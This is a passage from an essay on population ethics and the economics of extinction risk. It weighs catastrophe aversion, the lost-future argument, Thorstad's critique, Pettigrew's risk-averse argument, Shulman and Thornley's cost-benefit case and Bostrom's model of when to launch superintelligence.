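Scattered deaths can also prevent later lives, since the victims might have had children and grandchildren, but the argument assumes that the population eventually grows as large as it would have been without those deaths. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a summary of a book chapter, grants that the future is enormous and good but disputes that this is enough to single out extinction, because it thinks that conclusion depends partly on populations recovering. If they don't fully recover, bed nets and changes in fertility norms also affect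 how many people ever live, which makes preventing extinction less distinctive.

### Why a larger exponent cannot replace the argument

Catastrophe aversion can produce Parfit's ranking without any appeal to the future, but only if the aversion exponent, γ, is above about 69. The step from 99% to 100% outweighs the step from zero to 99% only when 0.99 to the power γ is less than one half. Making the last step ten times as large as the first, which is closer to what Parfit meant by "very much greater", requires an exponent of about 239.

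An exponent of 69 is too high, because a planner who used it would let 5.9 billion people die for certain to remove a one in a billion chance that all 8 billion die.

A much lower exponent is enough if we only want extinction to have overwhelming priority over scattered deaths. Suppose the future holds 10^17 lives and losing one of them is as bad as a death now. In the four-outcome example, extinction is then 12.5 million times as bad as the scattered deaths. Catastrophe aversion gives the same factor if we score each event separately with an exponent of about 1.7, or score total deaths with an exponent of about 3.4. The table compares the results, with scattered deaths set at 1.

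| Outcome | 10^17 future lives, no aversion | Each event scored, γ ≈ 1.7 | Total deaths scored, γ ≈ 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mass-casualty disaster | 1 | 2.4 million | 54,000 |
| Extinction | 12.5 million | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |
| End of births | 12.5 million | 0 | 0 |

The columns match on extinction but on little else. If we score events, the mass-casualty disaster is within a factor of about five of extinction. A government that accepted this formula would therefore have to treat an AI disaster that killed 800 million people as an emergency of nearly the same order. On the lost-future argument, the same disaster is no worse than scattered accidents. No exponent, however large, gives any weight to the end of births.

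### Whether it is a loss if people never live

Suppose a government can afford a vaccine against only one of two strains of flu, each with a one in a thousand chance of spreading to humans. The first would kill seven billion people at once and then ten million a year for the next thousand years. The second would kill all eight billion people. The first strain would kill 17 billion people in total, so its expected death toll is 17 million, compared with 8 million for the second.

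If additional lives have no value, the government apparently has more reason to prevent the strain that leaves survivors, which most people would find absurd. Catastrophe aversion makes this problem worse if we score total deaths, because that strain has the higher toll, 17 billion, and a larger exponent widens the gap.

A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that the ten billion later victims should not be counted. On this view, what matters is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. The first outbreak would change the world so completely that different people would meet and have different children, so the later victims would never have existed if the government had prevented it. If their short lives were still worth living, the outbreak did not make them worse off. When they are left out, the strain that kills everyone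 has more expected deaths, 8 million against 7 million, and comes first after all. But ignoring ten billion early deaths is also hard to accept.

Karnofsky gives another argument against the neutral position in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*. He compares three worlds, rating people's lives out of ten. World A has 5 billion people at 8. World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7. World C has 10 billion people at 8. If extra people are neutral, B seems better than A, because 5 billion people are better off and the rest make no difference. C seems better than B, because the worse-off half gains far more than the better-off half loses. C should then be better than A, which contradicts neutrality because C differs from A only in having twice as many people.

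Neutrality about happy lives is also hard to reconcile with concern about miserable ones. Nearly everyone thinks it would be good to prevent a future full of people who wish they had never been born. But if miserable lives make the future worse and happy lives don't make it better, any future that contains some misery is worse than no future, and we should welcome extinction, a conclusion few people who start out neutral want to accept.

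The total view avoids these problems by counting every happy life as a gain. Its best-known drawback is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Karnofsky gives a harsher version, in which the better world also contains 10^18 people in horrible suffering, as long as enough other people have mediocre but worthwhile lives. Parfit found the conclusion unacceptable and looked for a theory that avoids it. He admitted at the end of the book that he had not found one, a few pages before he made the comparison that total utilitarianism easily supports.

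Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, thinks the best reason to preserve life on Earth is that more worthwhile lives are better than fewer, and he tries to keep this reason without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. He proposes a threshold for a life well worth living and holds that no number of lives below it can outweigh one above it. On his view, extinction is still terrible if future people would live above the threshold. On other theories, how bad extinction is depends even more on how well people would live. If a life adds value only when it exceeds some critical level, or only when it raises the average, a future of mediocre lives could be worse than none.

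We may not need to settle this to use the argument, at least if the future is as large as its defenders think. Someone who gave a prevented life only a millionth the weight of a death would still count 10^17 lost lives as equivalent to 100 billion deaths. As Fanciullo points out, if humanity had ended in 1900, the world would have lost all the good in the lives of everyone born since. Many people will feel this would have been some loss, even if they don't think it would have been as bad as killing the same number of people.

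Karnofsky ends up undecided. If arguments of this kind were the only ones for working on existential risk, he would spend part of a billion dollars on it, but probably not most of the money.

### How much future there is to lose

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the size of the stakes. If humanity avoids extinction this century, it will face the risk again in the next, so we can't count every life until the Earth becomes uninhabitable as a benefit of avoiding extinction now.

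Thorstad works this out in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each brings the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the extinction risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and if it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999. Let v be the value of one century and r the risk per century. Surviving the present century is worth v/r, since it secures this century's value and gives us the same prospects again. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the chance of survival by r, so the gain would be r × v/r, which is v. Reducing this century's risk is therefore worth at most one century of human life, however high or low the risk is.

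If ten billion people live in each century and the extinction risk from all causes is 20% per century, extinction now would prevent about 50 billion future lives, not 10^17. In the four-outcome example, it would be about six times as bad as the scattered deaths, which isn't far from the factor of four that catastrophe aversion gives with an exponent of 1.2. Parfit's ranking still holds, because 50 billion is well above 7.84 billion, but it now depends heavily on the moral premise. If a prevented life has a tenth of the weight of a death, the lost future is equivalent to only 5 billion deaths, and the step from peace to 99% killed is the greater loss.

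A high risk of extinction can weaken the case for preventing it, though people who think extinction is likely usually expect the opposite. In Thorstad's model, a high risk shortens the future we are trying to save. *The Paradox of Doom* reaches a similar result because people who acknowledge a greater risk of extinction discount the future more, which gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it.

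Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the lost-future argument less than one might expect. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the present century's value when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times the present century's value when the risk is 0.2%.

Thorstad also re-examines Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is a larger reduction in risk than it sounds, because Bostrom's calculation works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many people who make the argument put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher.

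He applies similar corrections to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable model, the programme would cost between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life saved. Allowing for a 20% total risk per century raises this to between $50 and $200, because people who escape a pandemic may still die in another catastrophe. If the programme reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, more than the roughly $100 the best global health charities spend to save a year of life. The same corrections would apply to work on AI.

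The usual answer is that we live in an unusually dangerous period. Ord argues that today's level of risk is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, since humanity will either bring its new technologies under control or die out. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth about 10,000 centuries, and reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% would be worth about 100 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries instead, the same reduction would be worth only about 13 centuries. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for such a fall in risk.

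We may not need much evidence that the risk will fall this far. Even a 1% chance that it will makes surviving the century worth at least 100 centuries in expectation, twenty times the value in Thorstad's model. In a 2025 forum thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a commenter named Trammell writes that others had already refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject. That seems too strong. The reply from uncertainty restores very large stakes by relying on a small probability of an extremely long future, and not everyone is willing to let such probabilities decide what to do.

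### Reasons that do not count future lives

Some people care about the end of humanity for reasons that have little to do with how many people would come later. In *The Precipice*, Ord also appeals to the past, drawing on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between generations. Some 10,000 generations have kept humanity going, and on Ord's view we have a reason not to be the generation that ends it. Mogensen describes a related view, on which humanity is valuable in itself and we should conserve it as we would other valuable things that already exist.

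These reasons support Parfit's ranking without requiring a theory of population. The chain would survive a war that kills 99% of people but not one that kills everyone. The same reasons explain why the end of births would be bad. Thorstad's calculations don't affect these reasons.

Reasons based on a debt to our ancestors are much harder to weigh, though. For Parfit's ranking to hold, breaking the chain of generations would have to be worse than 7.84 billion deaths, and I doubt people who feel such a debt would agree that it is that large. A government also can't use the debt to work out how much to pay to reduce AI extinction risk by one percentage point.

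The reasons also have different implications for who would have to carry on. Mogensen notes that a person who wants to conserve humanity will naturally care whether our descendants resemble us in mind and body. Someone who cares mainly about art and science might be content if AI systems continued both.

### Aversion to risk and the case for hastening extinction

The lost-future argument normally multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what happens if we give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. We start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function leaves probabilities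 unchanged, we get ordinary expected value. In Pettigrew's example, the function raises probabilities to a power, and a power above 1 makes a person risk averse. With a power of 1.5, a 50% chance of 100 good years is worth about as much as 35 good years for certain.

Pettigrew considers four futures, valued in years of extremely happy human life. The weights in the last column are calculated using the power of 1.5.

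| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | close to 0 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

In ordinary expected value, the long happy future adds 100 times as much value as the long miserable one subtracts. With the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts about five times as much as the happy one, and the middling future adds too little to make up the difference, so humanity's survival has negative value overall. A risk-averse person who wants as much happiness as possible should therefore prefer a charity that works towards a painless end of humanity to one that works to prevent extinction.

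Pettigrew extends this to people who are not risk averse themselves. He argues that when our choices affect others, we should take account of their attitudes to risk and give more weight to the more cautious ones. Since most people are fairly cautious, everyone who accepts the total view would then have a reason to hasten extinction. Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Pettigrew takes the argument to cast doubt on setting priorities by combining theories of population and decision and accepting whatever they imply.

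This kind of aversion has the opposite effect to the catastrophe aversion in the previous section, which favours preventing extinction because it counts only deaths, and nothing can be worse than everyone dying. Once we also count the quality of later lives, a billion years of misery is far worse. Extinction is one way to rule that out, so caution counts against preventing extinction.

The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the long miserable future were ten times less likely, a person with the same degree of aversion would want to prevent extinction. Pettigrew accepts that his conclusion is fairly sensitive to this probability.

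*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) gives what seems to me the best reply. Even if avoiding a miserable future is our overriding priority, we could pursue it without ending humanity, by working against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of misery with the same chance of a middling or happy future than with the same chance of extinction.

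They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making misery more likely. People want children, so voluntary extinction is implausible. The other routes include engineered weapons, extreme climate change and a rush towards dangerous AI. A great-power war could leave survivors in a poorer and more hostile world, and advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

The appeal to other people's attitudes to risk also has problems. Pettigrew supports it with the case of a hiker who leads a roped group in bad weather and can't consult the others. If some of them are known to be cautious, it seems she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the natural explanation is her duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. On that explanation, a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing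 how the patient feels about risk in general.

A further difficulty is that our choices affect which people will exist in the future and how cautious they will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a couple can have a child in their turbulent twenties, who will grow up cautious and have either a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or they can wait until their stable thirties and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk but is certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have had the other one.

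Mogensen shows that it is hard to respect people's attitudes to risk while maximizing total welfare, even when the population is fixed. Suppose that two people each have a wellbeing of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so a planner who applies a cautious attitude to the total will still toss the coin. But if both people square the probability of winning, each values the toss at only 0.25 × 11, or 2.75, and would rather keep the 5. The planner therefore overrules both people even though she shares their attitude to risk. She could instead add up how each person values their own prospects, but Mogensen argues that this method conflicts with judging actions by their outcomes and may fail when our choices determine who will exist.

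Someone can still be risk averse on their own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe an odd consequence for such a person. In their example, our planet and another each have a 30% chance of dystopia and a 70% chance of utopia, and both will turn out the same way. We can end humanity now, or wait to see whether we can reach the other planet and prevent civilization there too. There is a 50% chance that we can. A person who squares probabilities considers the gamble too dangerous for either planet. Yet if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, they score ending humanity now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, so they should give up the chance to stop the second gamble.

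We can also combine the two arguments by applying a catastrophe-averse formula to future lives as well as present deaths. If extinction costs 10^17 lives and we score total losses with an exponent of 1.2, the extinction outcome in the four-outcome example is 1.3 billion times as bad as the scattered deaths, compared with 12.5 million times without aversion. The extra factor from aversion grows as we assume longer futures. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) shows that some ways of combining individual welfare make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even though there is a limit to how badly off any individual can be. Millner proposes a framework based on population ethics that gives catastrophes less weight.

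With Bommier and Zuber's function, by contrast, adding 10^17 future people brings the total so close to its maximum that losing 800 million of them makes practically no difference, even with the tiny parameter that gives such a loss real weight among people now alive. A planner who counted later generations would have to choose a new parameter, about ten million times smaller.

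## The view that the deaths of people now alive are reason enough

Someone who rejects both catastrophe aversion and the lost-future argument can still want governments to spend heavily on preventing AI extinction, because even a small chance of 8 billion deaths means many expected deaths. On this view, extinction should come first only if it is likely enough, or cheap enough to prevent, that money spent on preventing it saves more lives than the same money spent elsewhere.

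### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley work this out for the US government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They propose a ten-year programme against all three, with measures such as prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

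The calculation then has four steps:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if everyone faces the same risk, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
2. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
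3. The value of a statistical life is the sum a government uses for one expected death prevented, derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and we discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

Most of these inputs are cautious. The total leaves out everyone outside the United States and every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit is still $517 billion if we ignore everyone born later. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

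The 0.1-point figure is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. No data could confirm that judgement. On the most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error.

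The value of a statistical life, however, suits this purpose fairly well. Economists often derive it from what people pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in a given year. The programme would reduce each American's risk by about half that much per year and would cost about $1,200 per person over the decade.

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of the programme for AI safety and governance, and roughly $300 billion for measures against pandemics. The 181,500 lives are therefore not an estimate of what AI safety research would save. The same method implies, on the cautious assumptions, that the $10 billion is worth spending even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

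They also suggest valuing these deaths more highly than traffic deaths, because dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would be especially unpleasant. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a similar premium for deaths from cancer. The premium depends on how people die, not on how many die together, so a catastrophe-neutral person can accept it.

### Whether the lost-future argument demands too much

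Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on this calculation instead of the lost-future argument, which they say demands too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, nearly any sacrifice by people now alive is worth making for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that believed this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. It might also build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might fund all this with higher taxes on consumption and cuts to pensions and medical care, and voters would not put up with such a policy for long.

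Shulman and Thornley add that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Many of the best measures against extinction already pass a cost-benefit test because they also save people now alive, and further spending achieves less and less. Refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild are an exception, since they would save few people alive today. But many citizens care about the future, and Shulman and Thornley would count what those citizens are willing to pay for it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

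Someone who accepts the lost-future argument can reply that it may be true even if voters reject its consequences. Shulman and Thornley can grant this, since their claim is about what democratic governments can do and doesn't cover philanthropists, who don't need majority support.

The argument also justifies excessive spending only if the stakes are enormous. In Thorstad's model with a 20% risk of extinction per century, the 50 billion lost future lives add about six times the loss from the present deaths. A government that counted both losses would pay about seven times as much for the same reduction in extinction risk as one that counted only present deaths, a large but limited increase.

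Extra spending would also probably achieve more than that. Shulman and Thornley describe two measures against engineered pathogens, each of which halves the existential risk. If the risk starts at 1%, the first removes half a percentage point and the second a quarter of a point. The second is still half as useful as the first, which is not a steep decline for someone who thinks the stakes are enormous.

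The two policies would also set different priorities among catastrophes. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a much more effective way to save people now alive than to protect the future. A government that counted only present deaths would give nuclear war more attention relative to AI than one that followed the lost-future argument.

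### Estimates of the risk in 2025 and 2026

Shulman and Thornley took their AI figures mainly from work published between 2020 and 2022. Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10% by 2070, and the median researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Combining Ord's figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley calculated that an average American had about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, ten times the risk from car accidents. These estimates are now dated. Researchers in the 2022 survey thought machines had only an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059. The medians of 5% and 10% that Leigh cites are only slightly newer, dating from 2023 according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers.

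More recent estimates differ widely. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, they were 1%, 5% and 10%.

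The survey's threshold corresponds to the mass-casualty disaster in the four-outcome example, not extinction. Everyone dying within five years would also meet that threshold, so the figures are a rough upper limit on the probability the median expert gives to sudden extinction.

We can repeat Shulman and Thornley's calculation for AI alone. Suppose the catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the minimum to count as a catastrophe. With rapid AI progress, a 1% chance of this by 2030 means 330,000 expected American deaths. A safety programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save an expected 3,300 lives, worth about $23 billion at $7 million each. With slow progress, it would save 264, worth less than $2 billion. The benefits of a $10 billion programme would therefore exceed its cost only if progress is rapid. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the benefits would be ten times higher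 and would exceed the cost in both cases.

Whether to prioritize AI over other catastrophic risks also depends on how fast AI progresses. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Shulman and Thornley's AI measures are mostly research, which costs money. Slowing AI down would also make people now alive wait for its benefits, and some would die first. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to popularize the lost-future argument, now examines this delay from a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

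In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, everyone has the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old from then on, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

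that is, if x is below about 97%. If life would also be twice as good after a successful launch, the threshold rises to 98.6%.

The threshold is so high largely because Bostrom assumes lives of 1,400 years. He also considers a success that extends average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, which lowers the threshold to 33%. Many experts expect a smaller gain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert predicted a US life expectancy of 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If success added only those ten years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/50, or 20%. This comparison is rough, because the survey asked about life expectancy at birth and did not ask about launching superintelligence. But 20% is twice the median expert's estimate of the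 chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 with rapid progress. Someone who counts only the life expectancy of existing people could therefore favour a launch without believing that people would live 1,400 years.

### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The chance of disaster starts at p₀ and falls steadily at a rate r, so after t years it is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then

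(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

If waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when p(t) has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%, whether the risk started at 20% or at 95%. A launch at that level of risk carries 1.5 billion expected deaths. It is still the best choice in the model because waiting another year would lower the chance of disaster by just under two percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die during that year.

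Bostrom then adds further assumptions. The table gives the best delay in each version of the model, assuming safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
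| Discounting, and life twice as good after success | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The delays are short compared with a permanent ban, but they depend heavily on how fast safety improves. With discounting alone, if the initial risk is 80% and safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 76 years.

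In a more detailed model, safety work goes fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, because researchers can then test the actual system. Bostrom finds that it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. A cure for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would make a longer wait worthwhile, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

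Prioritarian weighting, which favours people who are worse off, generally shortens the wait. Poor and sick people have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and the sick are the least able to wait for a safer one. But if we decide who is worse off by assuming that a life is complete at about seventy, the old have already had theirs and the young have the most to lose, which favours waiting longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years after seventy seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, and that a successful launch would change this. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

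Counting future generations gives a very different answer. Someone who wants humanity to survive doesn't lose much when individuals die during the wait, because others replace them. For them, the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year this has a 0.1% chance of happening and safety work again removes 10% of the remaining AI risk. It is then best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's first version. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares similar risks and finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept more.

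Bostrom's conclusions about delay are compatible with Shulman and Thornley's case for safety research. If the initial risk is 50%, life expectancy with the best launch date is about 910 years when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and about 1,230 years when it removes 50%. A person who cares only about people now alive can therefore support a great deal of spending on AI safety and still oppose a long pause.

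### Eight billion deaths counted one at a time

In Bostrom's simplest model, a death matters only for the years of life the victim loses. Suppose everyone on Earth took an anti-ageing drug that killed each person independently with a probability of 97% and gave the survivors 1,400 years. About 7.76 billion people would die and 240 million would live. An AI launch might instead have a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of killing nobody. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the present 40, so both count as improvements in the model. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies.

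This applies catastrophe neutrality to superintelligence. The drug would be horrifying, but a catastrophe-averse person would prefer it to the launch because the drug's death toll is nearly certain. Someone moved by the lost future would also prefer the drug, because 240 million survivors could rebuild. In the launch's favor, it would leave no bereaved survivors and would treat everyone alike.

We can see how much this neutrality matters by adding a penalty for joint deaths to Bostrom's simplest model. The arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from his paper. Suppose that if everyone dies together, we subtract a further k times the 40 years that each victim loses. Launching is then better than never launching if

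(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 40k > 40,

or x < 1,360/(1,400 + 40k).

| Penalty k | Highest acceptable risk of universal death |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

A death in the universal disaster counts 1 + k times as much as an ordinary death. If each event is scored separately with an aversion exponent of 1.2, it counts about 96 times as much, and the threshold is 26%. That is far below 97%, but most people would still consider a launch at that level of risk reckless. To rule out a launch with a 1% risk, a catastrophe-averse person would have to treat a death in the universal disaster as almost 3,400 times as bad as an ordinary one.

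The penalty can be much smaller if superintelligence extends life by less. If a successful launch adds only ten years to the average life, the threshold is 20% without a penalty and about 2% when k is 10. A person who rejects the launch at low risk may therefore simply doubt that anyone will live for 1,400 years, without having a strong aversion to clustered deaths.

The same formula can represent the lost future. If each future life lost counts as much as one death now, k is the number of those lives per person now alive. With 10^17 future lives, k is 12.5 million and the threshold is about 3 in a million. With the 50 billion lives in Thorstad's model, k is about 6 and the threshold is 82%. The lost-future argument therefore rules out Bostrom's gamble only if the future would contain a very large number of lives, or if success would bring much less than 1,400 years of life.

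### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of arguing for reckless policies while leaving himself able to disown them by saying he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis implies no particular policy on its own, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong and some possible benefits of calling for one. He also says that he has left the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, for later work. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that this work "might never get done".

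The disclaimers are clear enough that the paper shouldn't mislead a careful reader. But leaving out future generations affects the result far more than most of the assumptions Bostrom varies. Adjusting the discount rate or the quality of life changes the best delay by a few years when safety progress is moderate, while counting humanity's survival changes it by decades in the illustration above.

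Haggstrom's stronger objection is that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would give them the most good years. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens after they die, but Bostrom discusses only concern for others now alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may want an earlier one for hers, so Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. A wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way.

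An existing person can have that wish, so counting it doesn't require giving any weight to the interests of people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley include it when they count what citizens would pay for refuges. Their method and Bostrom's both consider only people now alive, but theirs starts from what those people are willing to pay, and his from how long and how well they would live. If most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble, Shulman and Thornley's method counts against a launch that his supports.

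Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A patient can refuse risky surgery, and if the operation fails, everyone else survives. Nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A supporter of an early launch could answer that a ban is also imposed on people, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. That is a good reason to ask them, but it doesn't justify launching without asking anyone.

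Finally, the person-affecting view has problems that have nothing to do with AI. Thornley, who helps to make the case for counting only present deaths in government policy, argues against the view as a moral theory in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*. The best-known problem, which the example of the two strains of flu illustrated, is that when a choice affects who is born, a bad outcome may leave nobody worse off. Some philosophers accept that such a choice is permissible, and others have built versions of the view that avoid this verdict, but Thornley thinks a related dilemma remains. If a hasty launch left later generations with lives barely worth living, and a careful one would have led to different people with excellent lives, then under the versions that permit such choices, the hasty launch would not be wrong because of its effect on later generations.

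## What surveys show about clustered deaths and about extinction

Psychologists and economists have asked the public about both reasons, but in separate studies. In studies of clustered deaths, people compare large accidents with small ones, mostly involving fewer than a thousand deaths. In studies of extinction, people judge how bad it would be if everyone died or if nobody could have children. We can't infer people's views on one topic from their answers about the other, since someone choosing between two railway safety schemes is probably not thinking about the end of humanity.

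### Large accidents and small ones

Rheinberger and Treich review 19 results from studies in which people decide about risks to other people's lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. This count is a rough guide, because three of the papers contribute two results each and the studies test different attitudes. In some, people choose between a fixed number of deaths and a gamble with the same average, which tests attitudes to the total. In others, people judge whether one large accident is worse than several small ones that together kill the same number, which tests attitudes to the size of each event.

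For *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill hundreds. Rheinberger and Treich report that more than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents. In a 2012 study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues, the Swedish public had the same preference, but among public administrators, about 40% preferred to avoid large accidents, about 40% preferred to avoid small ones, and the rest had no preference.

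The London Underground commissioned research on the value of safety after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, report a 1994 study of 30 focus groups. The researchers asked 222 people whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the respondents, 20% agreed, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed.

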